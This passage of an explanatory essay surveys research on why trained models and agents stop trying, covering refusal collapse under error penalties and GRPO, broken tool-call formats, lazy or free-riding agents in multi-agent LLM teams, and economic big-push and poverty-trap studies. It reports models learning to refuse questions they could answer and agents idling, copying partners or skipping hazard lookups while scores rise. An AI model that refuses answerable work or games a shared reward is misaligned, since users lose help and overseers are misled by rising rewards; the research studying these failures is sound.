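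*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state a penalty for errors, as described earlier. In a talk of the same name, co-author Santosh Vempala recommended that the later stages of training also penalise an error more than an "I don't know". Several teams have trained models this way, giving 1 point for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Chow's rule therefore gives the success rate at which answering breaks even with abstaining.

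A trainer could reward abstention instead of penalising errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of L creates the same incentives as no penalty and a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. The second scale is a shifted and compressed copy of the first. The shift doesn't affect policy gradient training, and the compression only slows it down and gives other training terms more relative weight, so a model that collapses under one scale may well collapse under the other.

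### An anchor that loses its grip

Trainers usually add a second term, the KL anchor, to stop a model from changing too much. It subtracts points as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If training pushed a model towards refusing everything, one would expect the anchor to pull it back.

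Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 25% of hard ones, 80% of its training questions are hard, and the penalty for an error is 4.5. The break-even success rate is 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.725 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.125, so answering everything loses an average of 2.355 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of 0.145 points across all questions.

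Suppose also that the model uses one score, z, to decide whether to answer any question, so that its attempt rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With D for the average gain from answering (here −2.355), z₀ for the original model's score and β for the strength of the anchor, the score changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,D - \beta\,(z - z_0)\,\bigr].$$

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a choice becomes rare, which makes softmax policy gradient slow to revive it. Che and colleagues noticed that this factor multiplies the anchor's pull as well as the push from the reward. If the model starts at an attempt rate of 50% and β is 0.01, then by the time the rate has fallen to 0.1%, the push is 2.355 and the pull is only 0.069, before either is multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is now about 250 times smaller than it was at 50%, so the attempt rate keeps falling, but ever more slowly. The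 two forces would balance only at an attempt rate of about 1 in 10^102.

The anchor also penalizes total refusal very little. In this example the penalty is 0.007 points, while refusing everything raises the score by 1.18 points per question. Che and colleagues calculated that total refusal beats the original policy unless β exceeds about 0.14 for a model that begins by answering 80% of questions, or about 0.06 for one that begins by answering 99%. Typical values of β run from 0.001 to 0.05.

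Once training has changed the content of the model's answers, the anchor can even favour refusal, because it penalises the changed answers but not refusals that still match the original model's.

Other penalties would keep the model closer to its original behavior. If the trainer measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one, the penalty would grow without limit as answers disappeared. In the example, this would keep the attempt rate at about 0.2%. A penalty that pulled the score back more strongly the further it moved from its original value would keep the rate near 2%. Neither rate would make the model useful, but the model would still produce some answers to learn from.

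### How hard questions drag down easy ones

A model with a single score can't treat easy and hard questions differently, so its collapse is not surprising. Che and colleagues proved that a model with a separate score for each question would learn Chow's rule almost exactly. Real networks are in between, because they use most of the same parameters for every question but can still tell some questions apart. The table compares three versions of the example, all without an anchor and starting from an attempt rate of 50%. In the third version, the model has one score for all questions and an extra one for easy questions only.

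| Scores | Attempts at easy questions | Attempts at hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for easy and hard | reach 99% after about 750 time units | fall to 1% after about 43 |
| One shared score | fall to 1% after about 46 and never recover | fall to 1% after about 46 and never recover |
| Shared score plus an extra one for easy questions | fall to 1% after about 66, and later to 1 in 60,000; recover after about 800,000 | fall below 1% and stay there |

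The model in the last row can represent the best policy and eventually learns it. But the hard questions, which are more common and lose more points, drive the shared score down long before the extra score can make up for it. The extra score is updated only when the model answers easy questions, which soon becomes very rare. With a penalty of 1 instead of 4.5, answering everything would still lose points on average, but the share of easy questions attempted would fall only to about 48% before rising.

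Che and colleagues conclude that, in the models they analysed, collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, and abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training. The questions must also share parameters, meaning that the model decides whether to answer by using a shared signal with a limited range, such as a confidence score between 0 and 1. This limit slows the growth of the difference between questions worth answering and the rest.

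While this happens, the average reward in the example climbs from −1.18 per question towards 0. A trainer who watched only the reward curve would see steady improvement and could easily overlook the missing 0.145 points. Che and colleagues proved that the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. With one shared score, the loss is about 0.01 points after 100 units of training time and 0.001 after 1,000.

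The collapse also makes it hard for the model to recover by improving its accuracy. If the model became good enough at the hard questions, answering everything would be worthwhile and the push towards refusal would stop. But the model improves its answers only by giving them. In one simulation, average accuracy had to rise by 0.27 to remove the first condition, and it had risen by just 0.005 when the model began to recover by other means. Economists describe the same loop between earning and capacity in poor households, although here the loop prolongs an existing collapse instead of causing it.

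The collapsed state is metastable, like the divided economy in Giannini's model. A trained model can leave it, but only after a very long time. In the main simulation by Che and colleagues, the few answers that the model still gave began to earn points on average after about 11,500 time units. A deployed model usually takes whichever option is more likely, so it would have stayed silent until the probability of answering some question passed one half, which took between 30,000 and 50,000 units. With other penalties and levels of self-knowledge, some simulated models were still silent after 10 million units.

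### What GRPO does to the penalty

GRPO divides the differences in reward within a group of responses by their standard deviation. When the model rarely answers, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size.

Take a group of 16 responses in which one is an answer earning r points and the other 15 are abstentions earning 0. The average is r/16 and the standard deviation is |r|√15/16, so the answer's normalised score is

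$$\frac{r - r/16}{|r|\sqrt{15}/16} = \pm\sqrt{15} \approx \pm 3.9.$$

A right answer scores +3.9 and a wrong one −3.9, whether the trainer set the penalty at 1, 4.5 or 9. In effect, every penalty is 1, so the break-even success rate becomes 50%. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, answering loses 0.65 points on average under a penalty of 4.5, yet GRPO now encourages the model to answer. A trainer who set a high penalty to prevent confident errors would see some of them return.

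The original penalty matters again once groups contain several answers. If one of the 16 responses is right, one is wrong and the rest are abstentions, the right answer scores about +1.1 and the wrong one about −3.8. On questions with success rates between 50% and 82%, GRPO therefore pushes the attempt rate up when answers are rare and down when they are common. With separate parameters for each question, the attempt rate settles at a level roughly inversely proportional to the group size, which the trainer may have chosen for reasons of cost.

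GRPO does not prevent the collapse on questions below 50%, and at first it speeds the collapse up. The average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t² until there is only about one answer per group. Che and colleagues checked these predictions by training a decision rule with four parameters on top of an unchanged language model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not affect the drift. When the group size was increased from 64 to 256, the attempt rate at which GRPO's behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

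When all 16 responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Some trainers discard such groups and generate new ones until they have enough groups with differing rewards, a technique from the DAPO method. This doesn't change what the model learns from a given amount of generated text. At an attempt rate of 0.1%, about one group in 63 contains an answer. Discarding the others makes each update 63 times as large on average, without changing its direction, but each update also requires 63 times as much generated text. If the trainer uses an anchor, the anchor gets weaker, because it acts once per update and there are fewer updates. Trainers also limit how many groups they will generate, so in practice training may stall.

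### Silence without loss of skill

In their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on trivia questions chosen to meet the first condition. On 80% of the questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The break-even success rate was 82%. The model had to begin each response with a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not have caused the result.

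On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in each of three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. But when forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so these answers would have earned roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points each on average.

As a control, Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same questions, anchor and random numbers, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the push towards refusal had come from the hard questions through the shared parameters. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed model was below 0.0000000002,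 so both forces had vanished, as the theory predicted.

Automatic grading had marked some right answers as wrong, which made the hard questions look harder than they were. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 answers by hand and estimated the model's true accuracy on the hard questions at 30% to 35% instead of 23%. This correction put average accuracy over the whole mixture of questions at about 46%, still far below the 82% needed to make answering everything worth the penalties for errors.

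The silent model is right not to answer the hard questions, since answering them would lose points, but on the easy ones it is trapped, and not for lack of practice. The test suggested earlier, which makes an agent try and compares its reward with that of idling, would reveal this if the trainer looked at easy and hard questions separately. An average over both would suggest that the model was right to refuse.

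Such a trap can be temporary, as it was in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, though Che and colleagues ran it only once. Even before training, the model answered only 51% of the questions it could handle when allowed to abstain, compared with 91% when not. Its median probability of answering easy questions fell sharply by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median returned to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model was still unlikely to answer many of the easy questions. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.000.

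The smaller model had not recovered by step 8,000, and nobody knows whether it would have later. Because the larger model was trained only once, it is also unclear whether size, the lower starting point or luck caused the difference.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' fix is to train the model without the option to abstain, so that it must answer every question and report how confident it is that the answer is right. A cut-off applies only after training, when the deployed system gives the answer if the reported confidence is above the break-even rate and otherwise abstains. Trainers can therefore change the penalty later without retraining the model.

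The confidence report earns

$$1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a version of the Brier score, long familiar from weather forecasting, and the best strategy under it is to report the true probability. A model that is right 25% of the time earns an average of 0.81 by reporting 25% but only 0.39 by reporting 90%. The training signal on the report is 2(q − c), where q is the true success rate. It doesn't fade when confidence is close to zero, so a report that is much too low gets a strong correction.

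The confidence score must be combined with a separate reward for correct answers. On its own, it would encourage the model to get hard questions wrong, because a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns a full point. With 2 extra points for each correct answer, a model with a 25% success rate earns 1.31 points on average, which is more than it would earn by giving up. Che and colleagues proved that the extra reward must be worth more than 1 point to guarantee that giving up earns less at every success rate.

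In the simulations, when the model had a good sense of what it knew, the best policy under a penalty of 4.5 for errors answered 46.9% of questions and earned 0.199 points per question. After training with the penalty, the deployed model answered nothing. With the confidence report, it answered 44.2% and earned 0.194 points per question.

The results in real language models were less complete. At the start, the smaller model's confidence reports would have let it answer only 47% of a group of questions it got right more than 90% of the time. After 8,000 steps, that share was between 78% and 81% in three runs, and the model's accuracy had risen from 43% to 69%. The larger model, in one run, ended up answering 98%, with 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues attribute the smaller model's remaining failures to answer to their measure of confidence, which applied a simple linear formula to the model's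 internal state. They have not tested whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, used a similar method to keep models from wasting computation on long solutions that will turn out to be wrong. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to estimate, at each point in a solution, the chance that the final answer would be right. The system abandons the solution when this estimate falls below a chosen level. On olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it abandoned no attempts. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing which attempts to abandon. These results show that a cut-off applied after training can work well in another family of models, although Davidov and colleagues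 didn't study collapse.

A confidence score can still fail if part of its range gives no training signal. Che and colleagues gave the same reward for every reported confidence below the break-even rate. On questions the simulated model answered poorly, its confidence then stopped at the break-even rate instead of falling to its actual accuracy.

### Models that kept answering

Error penalties don't always make a model stop answering. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They tested two models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

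| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No documents, after training | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Documents, after training | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The model abstained much more after training, but mostly in place of wrong answers. Wei and colleagues also found that abstentions became more common in GRPO groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one, so the model was learning to tell the two kinds of question apart.

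Che and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their theory. GRPO's distortion turns any other penalty into 1, so it has no effect when the penalty is already 1. They also suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, to make answering everything worthwhile.

The second explanation fits only some of the results. When Wei and colleagues treated abstentions as errors, Llama answered almost every question and was right 52.2% of the time with documents but only 36.7% without them. At a penalty of 1, answering every question would gain a little with documents and lose about 0.27 points per question without them. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, the first condition for collapse was met without documents, yet the model still gave nearly as many right answers as before.

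The low penalty may be the better explanation. In the earlier example with an extra score for easy questions, the penalty of 1 caused only a slight dip, even though answering every question lost points. The conditions Che and colleagues identify are necessary for a collapse, but its depth also depends on the size of the losses and on how well the model can already distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

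Che and colleagues add that average reward also rises during a collapse. This is a good reason not to rely on reward curves, but it doesn't account for TruthRL's results, because Wei and colleagues also counted the right answers. Their closest result to a collapse came from their other model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest questions without documents. After training, it abstained 91% of the time, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Because it had got so few right before training, it was correct to refuse most of these questions.

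The evidence for the collapse is strong but narrow. Che and colleagues tested two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, on short trivia questions, with a mixture that the theory predicted would cause trouble. The models also had a dedicated marker for refusing, which makes abstaining an unusually clear-cut choice. Che and colleagues haven't tested models that refuse in their own words, and their theory leaves out some common features of training, such as limits on the size of each update.

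The first condition may nevertheless be common. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 public leaderboard that used the same scoring as TruthRL. Only three of the more than 36 leading models on it scored above zero. More accurate models should do better on the same questions, but trainers often choose questions that a model still gets wrong, which could bring the condition back.

### When tool calls break instead

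A model can also stop doing useful work because its output breaks. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models with GRPO on tasks that required several tool calls. The average success rate fell from 3.5% to 0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 12.5% to 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B.

To call a tool, these models must write special markers where the call begins and ends. Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of the markers began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually, most of its output was a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

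Although the model looked idle, training had damaged its use of one format's markers much more than its ability to choose and use tools. When Hao and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar tools in the format it had trained with, it scored 0%, while the original model scored 31.6%. When they also changed the format, it scored 24.75%, close to the original model's 26%.

Alternating reinforcement learning with training on correct solutions prevented the breakdown. The best version raised the average to 25.75% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.25% for Qwen3-1.7B. But with the unfamiliar format, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 12%, worse than the original model, probably because it had come to rely too heavily on the format in the worked solutions.

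A trainer can distinguish this breakdown from learned abstention during training. A model that learns to abstain produces valid refusals, its average reward rises towards zero, and its divergence from the original model stays small. When Qwen2.5-1.5B broke down in Hao and colleagues' runs, its reward dropped suddenly and its divergence rose sharply. Lowering the penalty for errors may help a model that has learned to abstain, but it won't fix malformed tool calls.

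## When effort pays only if others also make it

An agent with the skill to succeed, or an investor with the money to build a factory, may still be right to hold back when nobody else is trying. The original argument for a big push was about this coordination problem, not about a threshold that a household faces alone.

### The shoe factory

In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) estimated that about a quarter of the region's 100 to 110 million people had too little work or none. If a new shoe factory hired 20,000 of them and they spent all their wages on shoes, they would buy about 90% of its output, assuming a 10% profit. But they would also need food, clothes and housing, so the factory would have to sell most of its shoes to other people. If a million people instead started work in many industries that make what workers buy, they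 would become one another's customers, and factories that would have failed alone could survive.

Private investors would not arrange this, because each considers only the profits of one firm. Rosenstein-Rodan proposed planning all the new industries as one huge firm, which would benefit from the customers each factory created for the others. It would also have a reason to train workers, whereas a single employer may lose that investment when the workers leave for another company.

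### Everyone invests or nobody does

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, worked out when this argument holds. In the version of their model closest to Rosenstein-Rodan's, people spend the same amount on every good, and a worker at home makes one unit and earns 1. One firm in each industry can build a factory, which takes the labour of F workers to set up. Each further worker then makes α units. Factory work is less pleasant, so it pays 1 + v, and competition from home workers keeps every price at 1. With L workers per industry, universal investment and no investment are both equilibria when

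$$\frac{m}{1+v} < F < m, \qquad \text{where } m = L\left(1-\frac{1+v}{\alpha}\right).$$

The left-hand inequality means that a lone factory loses money, and the right-hand one means that factories make money if every industry has one.

Suppose each industry has 100 workers, a factory worker makes 2 units and earns 1.5, and setting up a factory takes 20 workers. A lone factory can sell 100 units. It needs 70 workers and pays them 105, so it loses 5. If every industry builds a factory, each has 80 workers left after set-up and makes 160 units. Wages come to 150 and profit to 10.

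The lone factory helps other industries even though it loses money. Its workers earn 35 more than they would at home and its owner loses 5, so total spending rises by 30. If half the industries built factories, the extra spending would let each factory break even.

Without the wage premium (v = 0), the two limits on F would coincide and the trap would disappear. A loss-making factory would then only reduce total income, which would make investment less attractive to everyone else. Murphy and colleagues describe two other ways a loss-making firm can help other firms. It can shift spending into the future, when other new factories will need customers, or it can help pay for a railway that they all use.

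Exports could also remove the trap, because a factory that sells abroad doesn't depend on local customers. Murphy and colleagues reply that home demand accounted for 72% to 74% of industrial growth in larger, fast-growing countries, and for 53% even in export-focused South Korea between 1955 and 1973. These figures reflect where firms sold their goods, so they don't establish whether firms could have sold more abroad.

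### Two agents that need each other

Learning agents can face the same problem. Suppose an agent loses 3 points whenever it tries and gains 5 if its partner also tries, while idling earns 0. If the partner tries with probability p, trying earns an average of 5p − 3, so it beats idling only when p is above 0.6. More generally, *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) shows that for cooperative learners, the learned value of a cooperative action depends on how often the other agents cooperate.

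Two agents that both start with an attempt rate of 0.5 lose half a point per attempt on average. Each therefore tries less, which gives the other less reason to try. With the softmax policy gradient described earlier, both attempt rates fall to 0.01 after about 42 time units. Two agents that start at 0.7 gain half a point per attempt on average, and their rates reach 0.99 after about 60 units. The two pairs are equally skilled, and in either pair each agent would earn 2 points if both tried.

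Larger groups are harder to coordinate. If ten agents must all try, an agent gains from trying only if the chance that the other nine all try is above 60%. If they act independently, each of the nine must try more than about 94.5% of the time.

### When a partner does the work

An agent may also free-ride, idling because its partner is already working. Suppose one agent's effort is enough to earn 5 points for both. The table shows what an agent earns in each case.

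| Situation | Partner tries | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| Both must try: agent tries | 2 | −3 |
| Both must try: agent idles | 0 | 0 |
| One is enough: agent tries | 2 | 2 |
| One is enough: agent idles | 5 | 0 |

When one worker is enough, trying is better than idling only if the partner tries less than 40% of the time. More effort from the partner therefore discourages the agent from trying, whereas in the coordination trap it encourages the agent to try. The pair's total reward is highest when exactly one agent works, so an idle partner isn't necessarily a waste, but the danger is that each waits for the other.

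The cost of effort can determine which problem a pair of agents faces. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each of two agents can either do a small job worth 0.35 to itself or pay to look up a hidden hazard in its partner's task. An agent gains 0.15 if it avoids its own hazard and another 0.5 if both agents avoid theirs. Assume that agents avoid hazards only when warned. If a lookup costs less than 0.15, the pair is in a coordination trap, because looking up is best only if the partner is very likely to do so too. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both would be better off if both looked up, but each does better by not looking up, whatever the other does. Above 0.30, both are better off if neither looks up.

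Malenfant tested existing language models on this game without training them for it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the hazard 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, so it often cooperated when it would have earned more reward by leaving the work to its partner. Fable 5 had almost stopped looking up the hazard by the time the cost reached 0.15.

### Lazy agents

Trainers often give every agent in a team the same reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) described a "lazy agent" problem in such teams. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) explains how it can arise. Once one agent is doing well, its partner's exploration interferes and lowers the team's reward, which discourages the partner from learning. A single clumsy agent stays idle for much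 the same reason, except that its mistakes lower only its own reward. Sunehag and colleagues got better results by training a network to divide the team's expected reward into a part for each agent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one agent could become lazy when two worked together on mathematics problems. One agent planned and checked the work, and the other carried out the steps. To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers hid one message at a time and recorded how much this changed the probabilities of the next message. Both agents contributed substantially before training. During training, the influence of the agent carrying out the steps fell almost to zero, and it often copied the planner, summarised the planner's messages or wrote nothing.

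One cause was that the training method divided each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one counts twice as much, so training favours ending conversations early. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same bias applies to wrong answers, but their formula would penalise a short failure more per turn.

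Telling the second agent not to give trivial replies raised accuracy only slightly on one test, from 74.4% to 75.6%. The full remedy removed the division, rewarded messages that influenced the next one, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
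|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, original training | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, full remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The repaired pair did better than a single trained agent, whereas the lazy pair had done worse. All three changes helped. On olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with all three, 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the division left in and 45.3% without the reward for influence. That reward is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a message can also influence the next one by misleading the agent that writes it.

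An agent may idle because its partner can do the task alone. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained pairs of small language models to cook soup in a simulated kitchen, giving both models the same reward. In a layout where each model could reach everything, deliveries rose from almost none to about seven per episode, but one model did the work while the other idled. In a layout where neither could finish a soup alone, the models learned to pass ingredients across the counter. Total reward therefore doesn't show whether a team is cooperating.

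A team can even score perfectly without cooperating. After Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1, team success in the hazard game rose from 22% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the best-looking option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, team success fell to zero.

### Paying for contributions

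One response to free-riding is to reward each agent for what it adds. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a "thinker" that writes out its reasoning and a "solver" that gives the answer. They credited the thinker with the team's reward minus what the solver earned alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on one mathematics test by 1.0 to 2.2 points in four models trained with GRPO. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a small set of competition problems, one model improved from 25% to 35% while another fell from 57.5% to 45%.

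The modest gains fit their theory. They proved that subtracting the solver's solo reward doesn't change the thinker's average update, because the solo reward doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. The subtraction can only make the updates less noisy. An agent in such a team may therefore stop contributing even with no incentive to shirk, because the shared reward carries so little information about its own work.

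Larger teams need a way to divide credit. One option is the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds to every possible combination of the others. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a shared reward gives a member who made only wrong claims as much as those who found the contradictions, while Shapley credit penalizes that member for the errors. Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as teams grow, so *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) instead compares the team's reward with and without each agent.

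Agents may not always need individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward and lets them learn their own roles. Large teams can also disappoint for reasons other than free-riding. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) links falling output per agent in debating teams to redundant answers and doesn't claim that the agents are loafing.

### When poorer or weaker agents drop out

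Coordination traps and free-riding can occur in the same game. Suppose five agents have 100 units each and can avoid a disaster by paying a combined total of at least 28 into a common pool. Each can pay either 10 or nothing, so at least three must pay. An agent's payment is wasted if fewer than two others pay, decisive if exactly two do, and unnecessary if three or more do.

Unequal wealth changes whose contributions a group needs. If one agent has 300 units, the other four have 50 each, and everyone can still contribute a tenth, the rich agent can save the group alone, but the poor agents can't save it without the rich one. Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, simulated a game of this kind with 200 learners, a fifth of them rich. Inequality made groups less likely to succeed, and the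 learners never did as well as in the best equilibrium the researchers calculated. In their 2022 study, Merhej and colleagues found that inequality also reinforced itself, with rich agents growing richer and poor ones poorer.

Agents can also differ in how much work they are willing to do. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) studied "labour games", in which a group must complete a number of units of work before a deadline. Each unit lowers the payoff of the agent that does it, and failure lowers everyone's payoff by more. An agent's capacity is the number of units it could do before failure would be no worse for it than doing the work.

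Suppose the group must do 10 units of work in 30 steps, and two agents have a capacity of 12 and two a capacity of 4. According to the theory, the stronger agents wait until 10 steps remain, then each do one unit. This shows each that the other will work, so both wait again, resume when four steps remain, and finish on the last step. Without a deadline, the group would never finish. The weaker agents do nothing, although an equal split would require only two or three units from each.

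The stronger agents delay in case someone else does the work, while the weaker ones hold back because they can't finish alone and don't expect enough help. Four agents, each with a capacity of 4, could share the 10 units, but none would start.

In experiments with four learning agents, the two stronger ones each did about half the work and the others did very little. When Schiavone and colleagues cut the cost of each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the weaker agents contributed more. The discount works like an attempt bonus that each agent receives only once, and it makes it easier for agents to show they are willing to work. However, it doesn't lower the cost of later units, and the weakest agent ended up worse off than before.

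### Whom to help

A trainer can distinguish a coordination trap from free-riding by making one agent try constantly and watching its partner. The partner should try more in a coordination trap and less if it is free-riding.

A one-time push to a single agent can fail in a coordination trap even if the push is large. Suppose both agents in the earlier pair try 10% of the time, and a trainer raises one to 90%. That agent loses 2.5 points per attempt at first and soon cuts back. By the time its rate has fallen to 60%, its partner's has risen only to 16%, and both then gradually stop trying. Keeping one agent at constant effort for about eight time units would work, because its partner's rate would pass 60% by then. The same approach would achieve almost nothing in a group of ten idle agents that all need one another.

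Helping everyone at once is more reliable. If both agents start at 50% and receive an attempt bonus of 1 point, the break-even rate falls from 60% to 40%. They pass 60% after just over two time units and then no longer need the bonus. In the factory example, a subsidy to one firm would have to continue indefinitely, while temporary subsidies to more than half of the industries could make all their factories profitable. Murphy and colleagues suggest that a government might only need to persuade investors that others will invest too. Persuasion wouldn't work on policy-gradient learners, because they respond only to the rewards they receive.

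Crediting each agent more accurately for its contribution wouldn't free the pair from its coordination trap, because an agent that tries alone adds nothing to the result and still bears the cost. Such credit helps more against free-riding, especially when an agent bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the benefit. In a second test, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that a lookup costing 0.10 was worthwhile only for an agent that received more than 45% of the reward for team success. Across nine different lookup costs, GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the hazard when its share was just below break-even, and always did when its share was just above it.

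## Whether a one-time push lasts in aid programmes

A trial can test for a self-reinforcing trap by giving some households temporary help and comparing them over time with similar households that didn't get it. If there is a trap, the gap between the two groups should last when the help carries households past a threshold and fade when the help is too small. However, neither result settles whether a threshold exists.

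### How to read a gap

The household from the earlier example has wealth of 100, earns 100 a year from casual labour, and needs 250 to run a business that earns 400. The table shows how much wealthier a gift makes it than an identical household that gets nothing (leaving out the value of the land itself). In the first three rows, both households keep half of their wealth and income each year. In the last row they keep 80%, so neither is in a trap.

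| Household and gift | Gap at the start | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps half, gift of 150 | 150 | 291 | 300 |
| Keeps half, gift of 100 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Keeps half, land that yields 50 a year | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| Keeps 80%, gift of 150 | 150 | 770 | 202 |

The trap is the same in the first two rows, but only the larger gift lifts the household over the threshold. Land has a lasting effect even though it doesn't lift the household over the threshold, because it yields a return every year.

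The last row is the easiest to misread. The household with the gift opens a business at once, while the other has to save until the fourth year. The gap between them grows faster than it does in the trap until then, but afterwards it shrinks by a fifth every year. Researchers who stopped after four years would see a large, growing effect and might well conclude that the gift had freed the household from a trap.

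How to interpret a closing gap between helped households and the others therefore depends on which group changes. Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia*, argue that if the helped households fall back while the others stagnate, the help was probably too small to get them over a threshold. If the others catch up, the help only sped up progress that would have happened anyway.

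### Six countries over three years

The Bangladeshi programme that gave cows to very poor women became a model for others, known as graduation programmes. These give households a productive asset, along with training and other support for a year or two, and then stop. *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) tested versions of the programme with 10,495 households across Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru.

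Each household in the programme chose an asset, usually livestock. Its average cost ranged from $437 to $1,228 across countries. (Dollar figures here and below adjust for local prices, except where noted.) Households also received training and regular home visits and, in most countries, a savings account, health education, and food or cash for several months. The package cost about as much as a household consumed in a year.

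When the programme ended, after about two years, people in the households assigned to it consumed $4.55 more a month than the comparison group's average of $78.80. The effect on consumption was about as large a year later. Livestock revenue was 42% higher at the end of the programme and 38% higher a year after that. By then, gains in physical health and women's say in household decisions had become too small to distinguish from chance.

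Honduras was the exception. Most households there chose chickens, many of which died of disease, and by the third year the programme had slightly reduced household assets. This is weak evidence about thresholds, since a household can't stay above one if its asset dies.

In Ethiopia, the programme raised households' assets by almost the full value of the transfer, but in the other five countries by less than half. On average, households seem to have used up part of the transfer early on and then kept their assets steady. Banerjee and colleagues found this surprising because standard theory predicts a slower adjustment. If there were a threshold, we would not expect any one household's assets to hold steady either, but the average can stay flat while some households gain assets and others lose them.

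Three years is also too short to show whether the programmes were worth their cost. By then, the benefits had not covered the costs in any of the six countries. If the third-year gains continued forever, benefits would be 133% of costs in Ghana and 433% in India. But the surplus would disappear if the gains shrank by 1.8% a year in Ghana or 31% a year in India.

### Ten years in West Bengal

*Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma, 2020) followed the 978 Indian households for ten years. The organisation Bandhan had offered the programme to 514 of them, chosen at random. The table compares average daily consumption per person and monthly household income in the two groups.

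| Time since the transfer | Consumption, no offer | Consumption, offer | Income, no offer | Income, offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $1.80 | $2.00 | $144 | $170 |
| 3 years | $2.20 | $2.50 | $271 | $313 |
| 7 years | $2.40 | $3.10 | $412 | $617 |
| 10 years | $2.90 | $3.53 | $497 | $680 |

Only 266 households accepted the offer. Some refused because of a rumour that Bandhan was trying to convert them to Christianity. The table includes every household that received an offer, so if those that refused gained nothing, the effect on those that accepted was nearly twice as large as the table shows.

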